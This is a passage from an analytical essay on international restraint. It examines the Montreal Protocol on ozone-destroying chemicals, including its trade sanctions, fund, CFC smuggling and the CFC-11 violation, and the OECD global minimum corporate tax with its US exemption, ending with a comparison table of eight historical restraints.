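Destroying ozone leaves the chlorine unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it. The damage is worst over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, explains that a ring of wind traps very cold air there in winter, clouds form in that air, and chlorine reacts with the cloud particles, which speeds up the destruction. British scientists reported the resulting "ozone hole" in 1985.

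CFCs released anywhere spread around the globe within a year or two. A country that kept making them while others stopped would therefore still be protected by nearly all the ozone the others had saved. It could also sell cheap CFCs, and refrigerators containing them, to the others' customers.

The temptation was much weaker for large rich countries. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the United States would gain $1,373 billion, at a cost of $21 billion, if it made the protocol's cuts alone. It would gain $3,575 billion if everyone made them. Most of the benefit would come from avoiding skin cancer deaths over many decades, so the figures depend heavily on how one values lives saved far in the future. But even a tenth of the estimated benefit of acting alone would exceed the cost.

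The balance of costs and benefits is different for a small country, because the benefit of its own cuts depends both on how much it emits and on how many of its own people the cuts protect. A country identical to the United States but a hundredth of the size would bear a hundredth of the cost, $0.21 billion, but get only a ten-thousandth of the benefit, about $0.14 billion, so it would lose by acting alone. Poor countries also had more urgent uses for their money, and many of their people did not yet own a refrigerator. The American government sacrificed little by agreeing to the protocol, so the harder test of restraint was whether smaller and poorer countries would join.

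### How the protocol works

The original treaty was fairly modest. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by half from 1998. They also had to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

Governments designed the treaty to be easy to tighten. Panels of scientists and engineers regularly review the evidence and the available substitutes. The parties can then speed up cuts in a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which binds every party without ratification by national parliaments. In practice they have decided by consensus. Adding a new chemical requires ratification. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

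Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person were allowed ten more years for each step. India and China still refused to join. Together they had more than a third of the world's people and a fast-growing demand for refrigerators, so they could eventually have undone much of what other countries achieved. To persuade them to join, industrial countries at the London meeting set up a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

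Finally, the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting to them. They also banned imports from non-parties of listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. This extended the method of the Bern match treaty, which had banned imports of poisonous matches. The parties considered banning goods made with CFCs that did not contain them, such as circuit boards, but decided this was impractical because customs officers could not tell how a factory had cleaned a board.

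### Barrett's tipping point

Barrett argues that the trade restrictions changed governments' incentives to join. Each country would otherwise have had reason to stay out and free-ride, but under the restrictions an outsider lost markets and suppliers, and the loss grew with each new party. Once enough countries had joined, the rest would do better to join too.

Suppose, for example, that there are 101 identical countries, and that giving up CFCs costs each one 6, after subtracting what it gains from the ozone its own cuts protect. Without trade restrictions, joining the treaty costs a country 6 and staying out costs nothing, whatever the others do, so none of them join.

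Now suppose that parties may not trade CFC goods with non-parties, and that each broken trading relationship costs both sides 0.1. If *k* of the other countries have joined, staying out costs 0.1*k*, because the outsider loses its trade with all of them. Joining costs 6 plus the lost trade with those still outside, which is 0.1(100 − *k*). A country does better to join when

0.1*k* > 6 + 0.1(100 − *k*)

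This is true when *k* is greater than 80. The last column of the table shows what happens if a fund pays each country 4 to join.

| Other countries that have joined | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Cost of joining with the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| 60 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 70 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 90 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The treaty unravels if it has fewer than 80 parties and grows to include every country if it has more. The payment lowers this tipping point to 60. The fund and the trade restrictions therefore strengthened each other, since the money reduced the number of countries that had to join before the restrictions could bring in the rest.

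A treaty of this kind still has to attract enough members to reach the tipping point, because a government that joins early loses trade with most of the world. The protocol therefore came into force only after at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it, so no country was bound until the group was large enough for exclusion from its trade to do harm. Counting consumption as well as countries made sense because a few rich economies bought most of the CFCs.

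Barrett adds that the threat to restrict trade was believable because the parties had their own reasons to carry it out. If they had kept trading freely with countries outside the treaty, production would have moved there, ruining their own manufacturers without protecting the ozone layer. Frankfurt had no such reason to turn away Basel's ribbons in 1719.

The argument is difficult to test, because an effective threat rarely has to be used. Every country eventually joined, as Barrett's account predicts, but they might have done so without the threat. Some of the best evidence comes from South Korea. Duncan Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules in the 1990s, reports that South Korea at first expanded its own CFC production, then joined when it realized what exclusion from Western markets would cost. India and China, which had large home markets, held out for money despite the restrictions.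 Trade pressure seems to have worked best on countries that depended on exports, while the fund did more to persuade the others.

### DuPont and the substitutes

A rival explanation is that governments banned CFCs because industry had found something else to sell. DuPont, the American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. In 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits. The business scholars James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company saw an opportunity in a worldwide ban, which would force customers to buy substitutes. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits, while the substitutes would be expensive and difficult to make, which favoured a company with large laboratories. Some European officials suspected at the time that the American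 position was partly meant to help DuPont.

DuPont's interests probably did make it easier for the United States to support the treaty, but the timing suggests that the substitutes did not come first. DuPont had started looking for alternatives in the 1970s and largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely. When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, nobody was yet selling commercial quantities of HFC-134a, which became the main replacement in refrigerators and cars and cost several times as much as the CFC it replaced. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson concludes that the controls drove the search for substitutes, and that the treaty's expert panels sped it up by bringing together engineers from competing firms. These engineers found some replacements that were cheaper than CFCs, particularly for cleaning electronics, which few people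 had expected in 1987.

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler raise a different doubt in a 1997 paper. They find that many countries had substantially reduced their CFC emissions before the treaty required it, and that richer countries cut more. They suggest that the protocol largely recorded what governments were already willing to do. That fits the EPA's figures for the United States, though countries may have made some of the early cuts because they expected the limits. Their suggestion does not explain why poor countries gave up CFCs in the following two decades.

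Neither of these explanations rules out Barrett's. In the example, a cheaper substitute lowers the 6 that each country pays to switch. Even if that cost fell to zero, the tipping point would still be 50, because a country that joined earlier would lose more trade than it kept. Substitutes made the agreement cheaper to carry out, but CFCs still had enough of an advantage that people broke the law to get them.

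### The black market of the 1990s

Industrial countries stopped making CFCs for ordinary use by 1996, but people there still owned tens of millions of cars and refrigerators that used them as coolant. Factories in developing countries could legally go on producing CFCs, and Russia had missed its deadline to stop. An American tax, which reached $5.35 a pound in 1995, raised the legal price far above what CFCs cost to make. Smugglers brought CFCs in disguised as legal recycled gas or as cargo bound for other countries. Customs officers in Miami ranked CFCs second only to illegal drugs among the contraband coming through the port.

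Estimates of the illegal trade in CFCs in the mid-1990s range from 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year. That was a large share of the CFCs still crossing borders, but only about 2 to 4 percent of what the world had made each year before the treaty. The parties responded in 1997 by requiring every country to license its imports and exports. Foreign donors paid Russia's producers to close, which they did by the end of 2000. Demand also fell as old cars and refrigerators were scrapped.

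### The return of CFC-11

The more serious violation came after the worldwide ban took effect in 2010. CFC-11 had been a standard gas for blowing bubbles into insulating foam. Every government reported that production had stopped, so the concentration of CFC-11 in the air should have declined faster and faster.

Scientists can calculate emissions of CFC-11 from changes in the amount in the atmosphere, because they know roughly how quickly sunlight destroys it. In round numbers, if sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes a year but the amount in the atmosphere falls by only 50,000, people must have released the other 50,000. Stephen Montzka and colleagues at NOAA reported in 2018 that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half since 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but those leaks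 could not plausibly have increased so much, so somebody was probably making it again. Concentrations had risen in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, and measurements in Hawaii suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

In 2019, Matt Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues traced much of the global rise in emissions to eastern China. They used monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where instruments record a spike when the wind brings polluted air. The team used weather models to calculate where the air had been during the previous days, then worked out which pattern of emissions would best explain all the spikes together. Eastern China had released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.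 This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody could say where the rest came from, because few stations were close enough to other possible sources.

Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had approached Chinese foam manufacturers. In 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government disputed the scale of the problem, but it inspected foam factories across the country, destroyed illegal production equipment and built more monitoring stations. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sent one foam-maker's manager to prison for ten months. Atmospheric measurements showed that global emissions had already fallen to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to their level before the rise, and that emissions from eastern China had fallen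 as well.

The violation lasted about six years before outsiders exposed it. It largely stopped within two years of being exposed, although the parties never imposed a formal penalty. The Soviet germ programme continued for much longer after its exposure, but the state itself was running it. China's government had little to gain from protecting small foam workshops. It had also accepted $150 million from the Multilateral Fund in 1999 to close its CFC plants, and it had a reputation to defend in a treaty that every other country belonged to.

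### Recovery and remaining emissions

The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-destroying substances over Antarctica have declined by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. It cites projections from the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The modelling study *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* finds statistically clear recovery in the upper stratosphere since 2000.

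The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. According to WMO (2026), the 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, with a peak loss of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of wind around the pole, and a NASA scientist estimates that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chemical levels had been as high as in 2000.

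The ozone layer is recovering more slowly than scientists once expected. In 2006 they projected that ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would return to 1980 levels by 2049, but by 2022 they had moved the date to 2066. University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that part of this 17-year change came from better estimates of how long the gases last. Cheating, including secret production of CFC-11, played only a minor role in the delay, and legal emissions mattered more.

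Many of these legal emissions come from a treaty exemption that lets companies make ozone-destroying chemicals as feedstocks, meaning ingredients that they turn into other products. Governments allowed this because experts in the 1990s thought that only 0.5 percent would escape and that the business would shrink. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the typical loss at 3.6 percent and find that feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Some of the growth comes from making newer refrigerants and plastics for car batteries. If losses continue at this rate, chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to 1980 levels in 2073 instead of 2066. The treaty's parties discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do (Earth Negotiations Bulletin,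 2025).

The parties have also extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries are gradually reducing them, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026. Its ban on trade with non-parties does not start until 2033, so most countries joined long before they could lose any trade by staying out. They may have anticipated the ban, but the fund and their long experience with the treaty probably mattered too.

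Money for the fund is becoming harder to raise. According to allAfrica, an expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from it for 2027–29. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new. The Ozone Secretariat calls this amount adequate, although it is little more than half the panel's lower figure.

At the same meeting, the parties failed to agree on new tools against illegal trade or on more monitoring stations, most of which would have been in the global South. Measurements also show more HFC-23, an especially strong greenhouse gas, in the air than countries' reported emissions can explain. The parties asked their scientists for further analysis and encouraged governments to share data voluntarily.

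## The global minimum tax on corporations

In 2021, governments agreed on a minimum tax for large companies that brings in revenue for the countries that enforce it. If one country taxes a company too lightly, another can collect the difference, so offering a low rate no longer attracts much business. The parties to the ozone treaty, by contrast, lost some trade themselves when they put pressure on outsiders by refusing to trade with them. The United States had done more than any other country to bring about the tax agreement, but in January 2026 it obtained an exemption for its own companies from two of the three main rules.

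### Competing for profits

The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 40.18 percent in 1980 to 23.58 percent in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. One of several reasons was tax competition, in which countries lower their taxes to draw companies or their profits away from each other.

A multinational company can benefit from a low tax rate without moving a factory. Its subsidiary in a high-tax country can sell goods cheaply to another subsidiary in a low-tax country, which resells them at full price and reports the profit. The low-tax subsidiary can also lend money to the rest of the group, or own the group's patents and charge for their use. Companies are supposed to price these deals as if the subsidiaries were unrelated, but often nobody else sells the same patent, so tax officials have little to compare the price with.

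In *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, Gidron, Wier and Zucman estimate how much profit companies shift to tax havens by comparing profits with wages. In Ireland in 2015, foreign companies reported about eight euros of profit for every euro they paid in wages, while local companies reported about half a euro. The paper counts the excess as profit shifted from elsewhere. On this measure, companies moved $1,038 billion to tax havens in 2023, or 34 percent of the profits they reported outside their home countries, up from 4 percent in 1975. The lost tax equalled about 8 percent of what governments collected from companies. The estimates for years before 2015 are rougher because they assume that American companies always did about half of the shifting.

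Small countries gain the most from undercutting other countries' tax rates. Suppose a country whose own companies earn $1 billion cuts its rate from 25 to 5 percent. It loses $200 million, which it can recover by attracting $4 billion of foreign profit. A country whose companies earn $1 trillion would have to attract $4 trillion, nearly four times the profit that all the world's companies shifted in 2023. Large countries therefore cannot gain from this competition, but they can lose revenue when other countries undercut them.

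Governments lost less revenue than the fall in tax rates suggests. The average rate companies paid fell by about a third over several decades, but corporate profits grew from 14 to 20 percent of world income between 1975 and 2023, so tax revenue roughly kept pace with income. Tax competition mostly deprived governments of the extra revenue that the growth in profits would have brought.

Some economists think tax competition is good. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that governments will take as much as they can, and that competition between them protects taxpayers. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Michel (2026) makes a related point in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, arguing that a tax that moves money from companies to governments is a gain only if governments spend it better. However, competition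 restrains only taxes on things that can move. Total taxes in rich countries are a larger share of the economy than in 1980, so tax competition seems to have had more effect on who pays than on how much governments collect. Still, many governments wanted to stop competing and had failed to do so for decades.

### Three ways to collect the same tax

On 8 October 2021, 136 countries agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15 percent for companies with yearly revenue above €750 million. They negotiated the plan, called Pillar Two, through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. A country acting alone can impose a minimum tax on its own companies' foreign profits, as the United States did in 2017. But *The Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Tax Competition* (Devereux and Vella, 2023) explains that this puts those companies at a disadvantage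 and gives them a reason to move their headquarters abroad.

Under the 2021 plan, three kinds of government can claim the missing tax. The low-tax country has the first claim if it charges its own top-up (the "qualified domestic minimum top-up tax"). If it does not, the country where the company has its headquarters can collect the tax under the "income inclusion rule". If neither acts, the "undertaxed profits rule" lets other countries where the company operates share the tax, based on each one's share of the company's employees and physical property.

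A subsidiary that earns 100 million in a country with a 5 percent tax pays 5 million there and owes another 10 million to reach the minimum. The table shows the result in millions, leaving out exemptions and other taxes.

| Who charges the top-up | Low-tax country gets | Headquarters country gets | Other countries get | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Low-tax country | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
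| Headquarters country | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Other countries | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

Without the agreement, a low-tax country that raised its rate to 15 percent might have lost the subsidiary, but now the company pays 15 million whatever that country does. The country can either collect all of it or leave 10 million to foreign governments. Bloomberg Tax's *Pillar Two Unites Tax Cooperation With Economic Self-Interest* explains why such countries adopt the top-up: "if they don't tax it, someone else will".

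The minimum tax lowers *g*, the gain from defecting, to zero or less in the condition for staying bound, *g* ≤ *p·s* + *r*. Most agreements instead try to raise the right-hand side through inspections and penalties. No court has to punish a country that keeps its low rate, and the governments that enforce the rule gain revenue by doing so. They still need honest accounts from the companies, but they do not need every country to take part. The OECD's tax chief, Pascal Saint-Amans, said "We don't need them" when asked in November 2021 about countries outside the deal.

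But some country has to go first, and a low-tax country has no reason to charge a top-up tax until others are ready to. Devereux, in a separate paper, argues that large headquarters countries have enough reason to adopt the rules, and that the countries hosting subsidiaries then have a reason to follow. A headquarters country might still prefer to spare its own companies the tax. The backstop is meant to prevent this by letting other governments collect the tax instead.

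Cui (2024), in *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax*, calls the backstop's power to enforce the rules "illusory". Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, point out that a company can avoid the backstop by keeping its staff and property out of the countries that use it. The backstop also has a political weakness, because the countries using it must be willing to tax companies from a powerful state on profits made elsewhere.

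Negotiators published the rule giving low-tax countries first claim to the revenue only in December 2021, two months after the agreement. In the policy brief *Pillar 2*, Devereux, Vella and Heydon Wardell-Burrus noted that the rule changed the order in which countries collect the tax, and therefore which of them get the revenue. Large countries had expected to collect much of it themselves. Leaving it to the havens worked much like a side payment and gave the havens a reason to keep the tax.

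### Exemptions and credits

Governments never fully agreed on what the tax was for. Some wanted to stop companies from reporting profits in places where they did little business. Others also wanted to stop countries from using low taxes to attract factories and offices. They compromised by exempting profit equal to a percentage of a subsidiary's payroll and physical property, eventually 5 percent of each.

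If the subsidiary in the example has a payroll of 200 million and property worth 200 million, 20 million of its profit is exempt. The top-up of 10 percent then applies to 80 million, so the company owes 8 million instead of 10 million and pays 13 million in all. If the country abolishes its ordinary tax, the top-up becomes 15 percent of 80 million, and the company pays 12 million. A country that wants to attract companies therefore has a reason to cut its ordinary corporate tax to zero and collect everything through the top-up. Devereux and Vella identify the tax due under the top-up alone as the true floor. It is lower than 15 percent of profit, but a country cannot go below it just by cutting rates.

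A country can tax a company below the minimum rate by giving money back. Suppose a company earns 100 million in a country that charges 15 percent but gives it a tax credit of 10 million, for example for research. An ordinary credit counts as a reduction in tax, so the rate falls to 5 percent and the top-up cancels the benefit. But the rules count a credit as income if the government would pay it in cash to a company that owed too little tax to use it. Under the rules, the company has then paid 15 million on income of 110 million, or 13.6 percent. Ignoring the payroll exemption, it owes a top-up of 1.5 million, so its net payment is 6.5 million.

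The January 2026 package made credits more generous still by counting certain credits for spending or production as tax paid. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* gives the main limit as 5.5 percent of local payroll or of the yearly depreciation of property, whichever is higher. A payroll of 200 million therefore allows credits of up to 11 million. If the subsidiary has enough qualifying costs, it can pay 15 million in tax, get 10 million back and owe no top-up. Its net payment is then 5 million, the same as before the agreement.

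These credits are harder to abuse than a low rate, because a company that only shifts profits on paper to a letterbox subsidiary with no staff would get almost nothing under the new rule. But countries can again undercut one another to attract real investment. Tax Foundation's *Pillar Two Unintended Consequences* warns of a subsidy war that poor countries cannot afford to join. A cash credit has to come out of a government's budget, while a low rate costs nothing if no company comes.

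### Adoption

The European Union passed a directive on the tax at the end of 2022, and the first countries began applying the tax in 2024. According to the Tax Foundation, 29 countries had adopted all three rules by 2025, another 13 had adopted the low-tax country's top-up and the headquarters rule, and 12 had adopted only the top-up. By July 2026, more than 60 countries and territories had introduced the tax in some form, but China, India and the United States had not.

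Many tax havens adopted the minimum tax too. Six of the 15 places with no general corporate tax now charge large companies 15 percent: the Bahamas, Bahrain, Bermuda, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and Jersey. So do nine of the 18 countries with rates below 15 percent, including Ireland and Hungary. Bermuda had guaranteed its companies freedom from any new tax on profits until 2035, then introduced one anyway. These governments had resisted pressure to raise taxes for decades, but changed course within about two years once other governments could collect the money. The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands still charge nothing.

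The design did not require every country to join. World Commerce Review's *How the GMT changes the taxation of MNEs*, a column based on OECD research, forecast that the tax would reach 90 percent of large multinationals by the end of 2025. This assumed governments would apply the rules to American companies.

### The American exemption

Janet Yellen, President Joe Biden's treasury secretary, did much to bring about the 2021 agreement, but Congress never wrote it into law. Republicans objected that it would make American companies less competitive and let foreign governments tax them. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States.

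That alone would not have protected American companies. Other countries could still tax them under the backstop, and under the headquarters rule when an American group owned subsidiaries through a European company. The administration demanded an exemption from both rules. Congressional Republicans backed the demand with a provision in Trump's tax bill that critics called the "revenge tax". It would have let the government impose extra taxes on foreign-owned companies, and on investors from countries that charged American companies "unfair foreign taxes".

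In June 2025 the other members of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed to exempt American corporate groups, and Republicans dropped the provision. Nearly 150 countries accepted the resulting arrangement on 5 January 2026 (Hussein, 2026, *Under Biden, America got 150 countries to agree a 15% global corporate tax*). Unlike Britain, which had used its power to impose its ban on slave trading on weaker countries, the United States used its power to escape a restraint it had promoted.

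The exemption applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reports that a company qualifies if its headquarters country has a tax rate of at least 20 percent, its own domestic minimum tax and a tax on worldwide profits, and had these laws in place before 2026. Only the United States has met these conditions so far. Its companies no longer face the headquarters rule or the backstop, but they still have to pay any top-up tax that a low-tax country itself charges.

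How much this weakens the system depends partly on the continuing American tax on foreign profits. Michel argues that the exemption changed little because American companies were already paying a similar tax. He notes that when OECD researchers left American groups out of their sample, the estimated effect of the global tax grew, as one would expect if those groups were already paying closer to the minimum. But the OECD thinks a temporary exemption may also have contributed to that result.

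The American tax also differs from the global one because it averages a company's foreign profits across countries. If a company earns 100 million tax-free in a haven and another 100 million in a country that takes 30 percent, its average foreign rate is 15 percent, and it may owe little or nothing more at home. The global rules apply to each country separately and would charge up to 15 million on the profit in the haven. Michel is right that American companies still face a minimum, but it leaves them more reason to shift profits than the global one would.

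### What the tax has raised

The OECD's forecasts have fallen over time, and its estimate for the first year is lower than the two earlier ones.

| OECD estimate | Extra revenue per year | Share of corporate tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, 2023 | $220 billion | 9% |
| Forecast, 2024 | $155–192 billion | 6.5–8.1% |
| First-year result, for 2024 | $90–124 billion | 2.4–3.4% |
| Revised forecast, July 2026 | $91–155 billion | 3.2–5.4% |

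The 2024 forecast comes from the OECD's *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024), and Thomas reported the first-year result for Reuters. The revised forecast accounts for the American exemption and the new treatment of credits, and EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026) gives it in dollars. In dollars, the tax raised about half of what the OECD projected in 2023. Michel's figure of about a third compares percentages that the OECD measured against different totals. The first year was also incomplete, because Bermuda, Jersey and several other havens started only in 2025.

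*MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD paper, estimates the first-year effect by comparing companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it, before and after the tax began. Tax rates rose by 1 to 2 percentage points more among the companies that had to pay. Investment and employment did not measurably fall. The comparison works well for mid-sized multinationals, but most shifted profit probably belongs to much larger companies, which may respond differently.

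Michel thinks it is too early to conclude that investment is safe. He takes the paper's estimate of a 1.7-point rise in tax rates, applies other research on how companies respond to tax, and calculates that investment would eventually fall by about 8 percent. He is right that one year is too short to tell. But 8 percent seems high for a tax that, as he acknowledges, exempts a return on payroll and property.

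Only forecasts of the tax's effect on profit shifting are available so far. The OECD (2026) expects the tax to reduce profit shifting by 22.6 to 44.6 percent and to narrow the differences between countries' effective tax rates by 19 to 25 percent. Gidron and colleagues' measurements stop in 2023, the year before the tax began. They show that shifting peaked just before a major American tax reform took effect in 2018 and then declined. By 2023 it was 34 percent of foreign profits, slightly below the 36 percent of 2015. American companies accounted for all of the decline after 2018. They shifted more than half of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41 percent in 2023, while the share for other companies rose from 27 to 31 percent.

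The American decline followed a 2017 law that introduced a minimum tax on foreign profits and cut the American corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent. A decline after the minimum tax seems to support Michel's argument that countries could have acted separately. But companies had less reason to move profits out of the United States partly because it had yielded to tax competition by cutting its own rate.

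The long fall in tax rates has also stopped, although the agreement cannot have been the only cause. OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026) puts the average rate for the countries in the negotiations at 28.0 percent in 2000, 21.5 percent in 2019 and 21.2 percent in both 2020 and 2026. The decline ended a year before the agreement and four years before anyone paid the tax. Governments may have anticipated a deal, since talks on a minimum were under way by 2019, but the cost of the pandemic also gave them a reason to stop cutting rates. Koch and colleagues find that low-tax countries now compete more through credits and special regimes.

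### Whether the system survives

The exemption weakened the safeguard that made undercutting pointless. If a low-tax country stops charging its own top-up tax, no other country can now collect it from an American group, apart from any tax the United States itself charges. This gap is large because American groups accounted for about half of all shifted profit in 2015.

Repealing the top-up would still be risky. Suppose a country with a 5 percent tax hosts two subsidiaries that each earn 100 million, one American and one German. The country collects 30 million with its top-up. If it repeals the top-up, it collects only 10 million, and Germany collects the other 10 million due from the German group. The country would have to attract another 400 million of American profit, taxed at 5 percent, to recover the lost 20 million. The American group would also save less than it seems to, because it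 can normally subtract a foreign top-up from its tax bill at home.

A country might try to charge the top-up only to companies that would otherwise pay it elsewhere, and exempt American companies. Governments foresaw this and promised in the January package to do further work to keep such conditional taxes from counting under the rules. If they succeed, a low-tax country will have to charge the top-up to all companies or to none.

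So far the havens seem to prefer charging everyone. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda all expect large windfalls. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes a *Financial Times* interview in which Guernsey's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, said that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving because of the tax. Ireland is a better test, because many of its largest taxpayers are American. *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (Irish Times, 2 December 2026) reported that the government expects €5 billion from the top-up in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, revenue it will be reluctant to give up.

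But havens that collect more money may still be competing. They can return some of it through credits, and large companies may be waiting to see how the rules settle before they move. In a 2025 article, Vella judges the tax's effect on the international system to be "at best, mixed". He blames the policy itself, because it helps preserve a system that still taxes profits where companies report them, and companies can move those profits. His criticism is fair if the aim was to end tax competition, but the agreement has done more to make havens charge large companies some tax than the decades of attempts before it.

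The tax will probably survive the American exemption, with a lower floor than governments announced in 2021. It would be in much more danger if other large economies also won exemptions. Wolters Kluwer names China, India and Brazil as likely applicants, and Koch and colleagues note that Brazil has already asked. Each new exemption would leave fewer companies for other countries to tax, so low-tax countries would have less reason to keep their own top-up taxes. Governments have agreed to review the arrangement by 2029 and to correct it if companies from exempt countries have a substantial advantage. A correction would mean taking back part of the exemption from the United States, which won it by threatening to retaliate.

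## Why some restraints held and others failed

This table applies the five tests to the eight cases. The last column covers both duration, which is the fifth test, and outcome.

| Restraint | Was the advantage real? | Did people know of it? | Did they forgo it? | Did it cross borders? | Enforcement | Duration and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign contact in Japan | Moderate, then very large | Roughly | Mostly, but guns stayed in use | No, one government | Hostages, checkpoints and the sea | About 215 years, until foreign warships came |
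| Ribbon loom | Up to 16 ribbons at once | Yes | Only in some guild towns | On paper | Edicts left to princes and cities | Leaked from 1685; Prussia allowed the loom in 1749 |
| Atlantic slave trade | About 1.8% of British income a year | Yes | Britain from 1807, the last importers from 1867 | Yes | Patrols, payments and threats | British ban has held for 219 years |
| White phosphorus matches | Under 5% of costs | Yes | Yes, in matches | Yes, 48 parties | Import bans, and a tax in the United States | Treaty in force since 1912 |
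| Child labour in the United States | Real in some mills, but shrinking | Yes, and some overrated it | Mostly | Between states | Federal ban on interstate sales | Since 1938, with continuing violations |
| Biological weapons | Small for the United States, unclear for the Soviet Union | Disputed | The United States did, the Soviet Union did not | On paper | Almost none | American restraint has held for 57 years; Soviet cheating began at once |
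| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Cheap and convenient | Yes | 99.5% phased out | Yes, every country | Trade restrictions, a fund and air measurements | First limits in 1989; holding despite some cheating |
| Low corporate taxes | Large for small havens | Yes | Partly, since credits can undercut the minimum | Yes, over 60 countries and territories | Other governments collect the missing tax | Since 2024; weakened by the American exemption |

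### What supported restraint

The restraints that lasted usually came with a rule that made undercutting unprofitable. The match treaty, the ozone treaty and the American child labour law all closed markets to the offending goods. The minimum tax leaves markets open but lets other governments take what a company saves in a low-tax country. Neither the treaty against biological weapons nor the 1919 convention on working hours had such a rule.

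The ribbon loom is an exception, because the emperors banned its products and still failed to stop its use. Governments in the match and ozone treaties closed their markets to protect their own manufacturers, whereas Frankfurt would have been enforcing the ban to protect manufacturers in Augsburg. A trade measure seems to work when those responsible for enforcing it would be worse off if they didn't enforce it.

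Britain's sugar policy is better evidence than a count of cases, because Parliament opened its market to slave-grown sugar while naval patrols against the slave trade continued, and the slave trade grew.

Only one of the successes, the suppression of the slave trade, had a dominant enforcer, and even there Britain needed help. British patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people but reduced the trade only modestly, according to Marginal Revolution's summary of Gwee and Tan's research. The large fall came after Brazil's law of 1850, when nearly 80 percent of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags. Relying on one powerful state is also risky because a country that can impose a restraint on others can usually leave it, as the minimum tax illustrates.

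Higher authorities were more successful at restraining a practice when they had real power over it. The shogunate had that power, Congress secured it only in 1941, and the Holy Roman emperor never had it.

Side payments helped most when the payer could stop them. The ozone fund has paid developing countries over many years as they switched away from ozone-depleting chemicals, and a low-tax country receives revenue from the top-up tax only while it charges that tax. Britain's payments to Spain and Portugal mostly bought signatures on treaties that slavers evaded for decades. Payments at home can also matter, as when Britain gave slave owners £20 million, which left them with less reason to resist emancipation. According to Marginal Revolution, Britain borrowed that money and finished repaying the debt only in 2015, which spread the cost over about 180 years.

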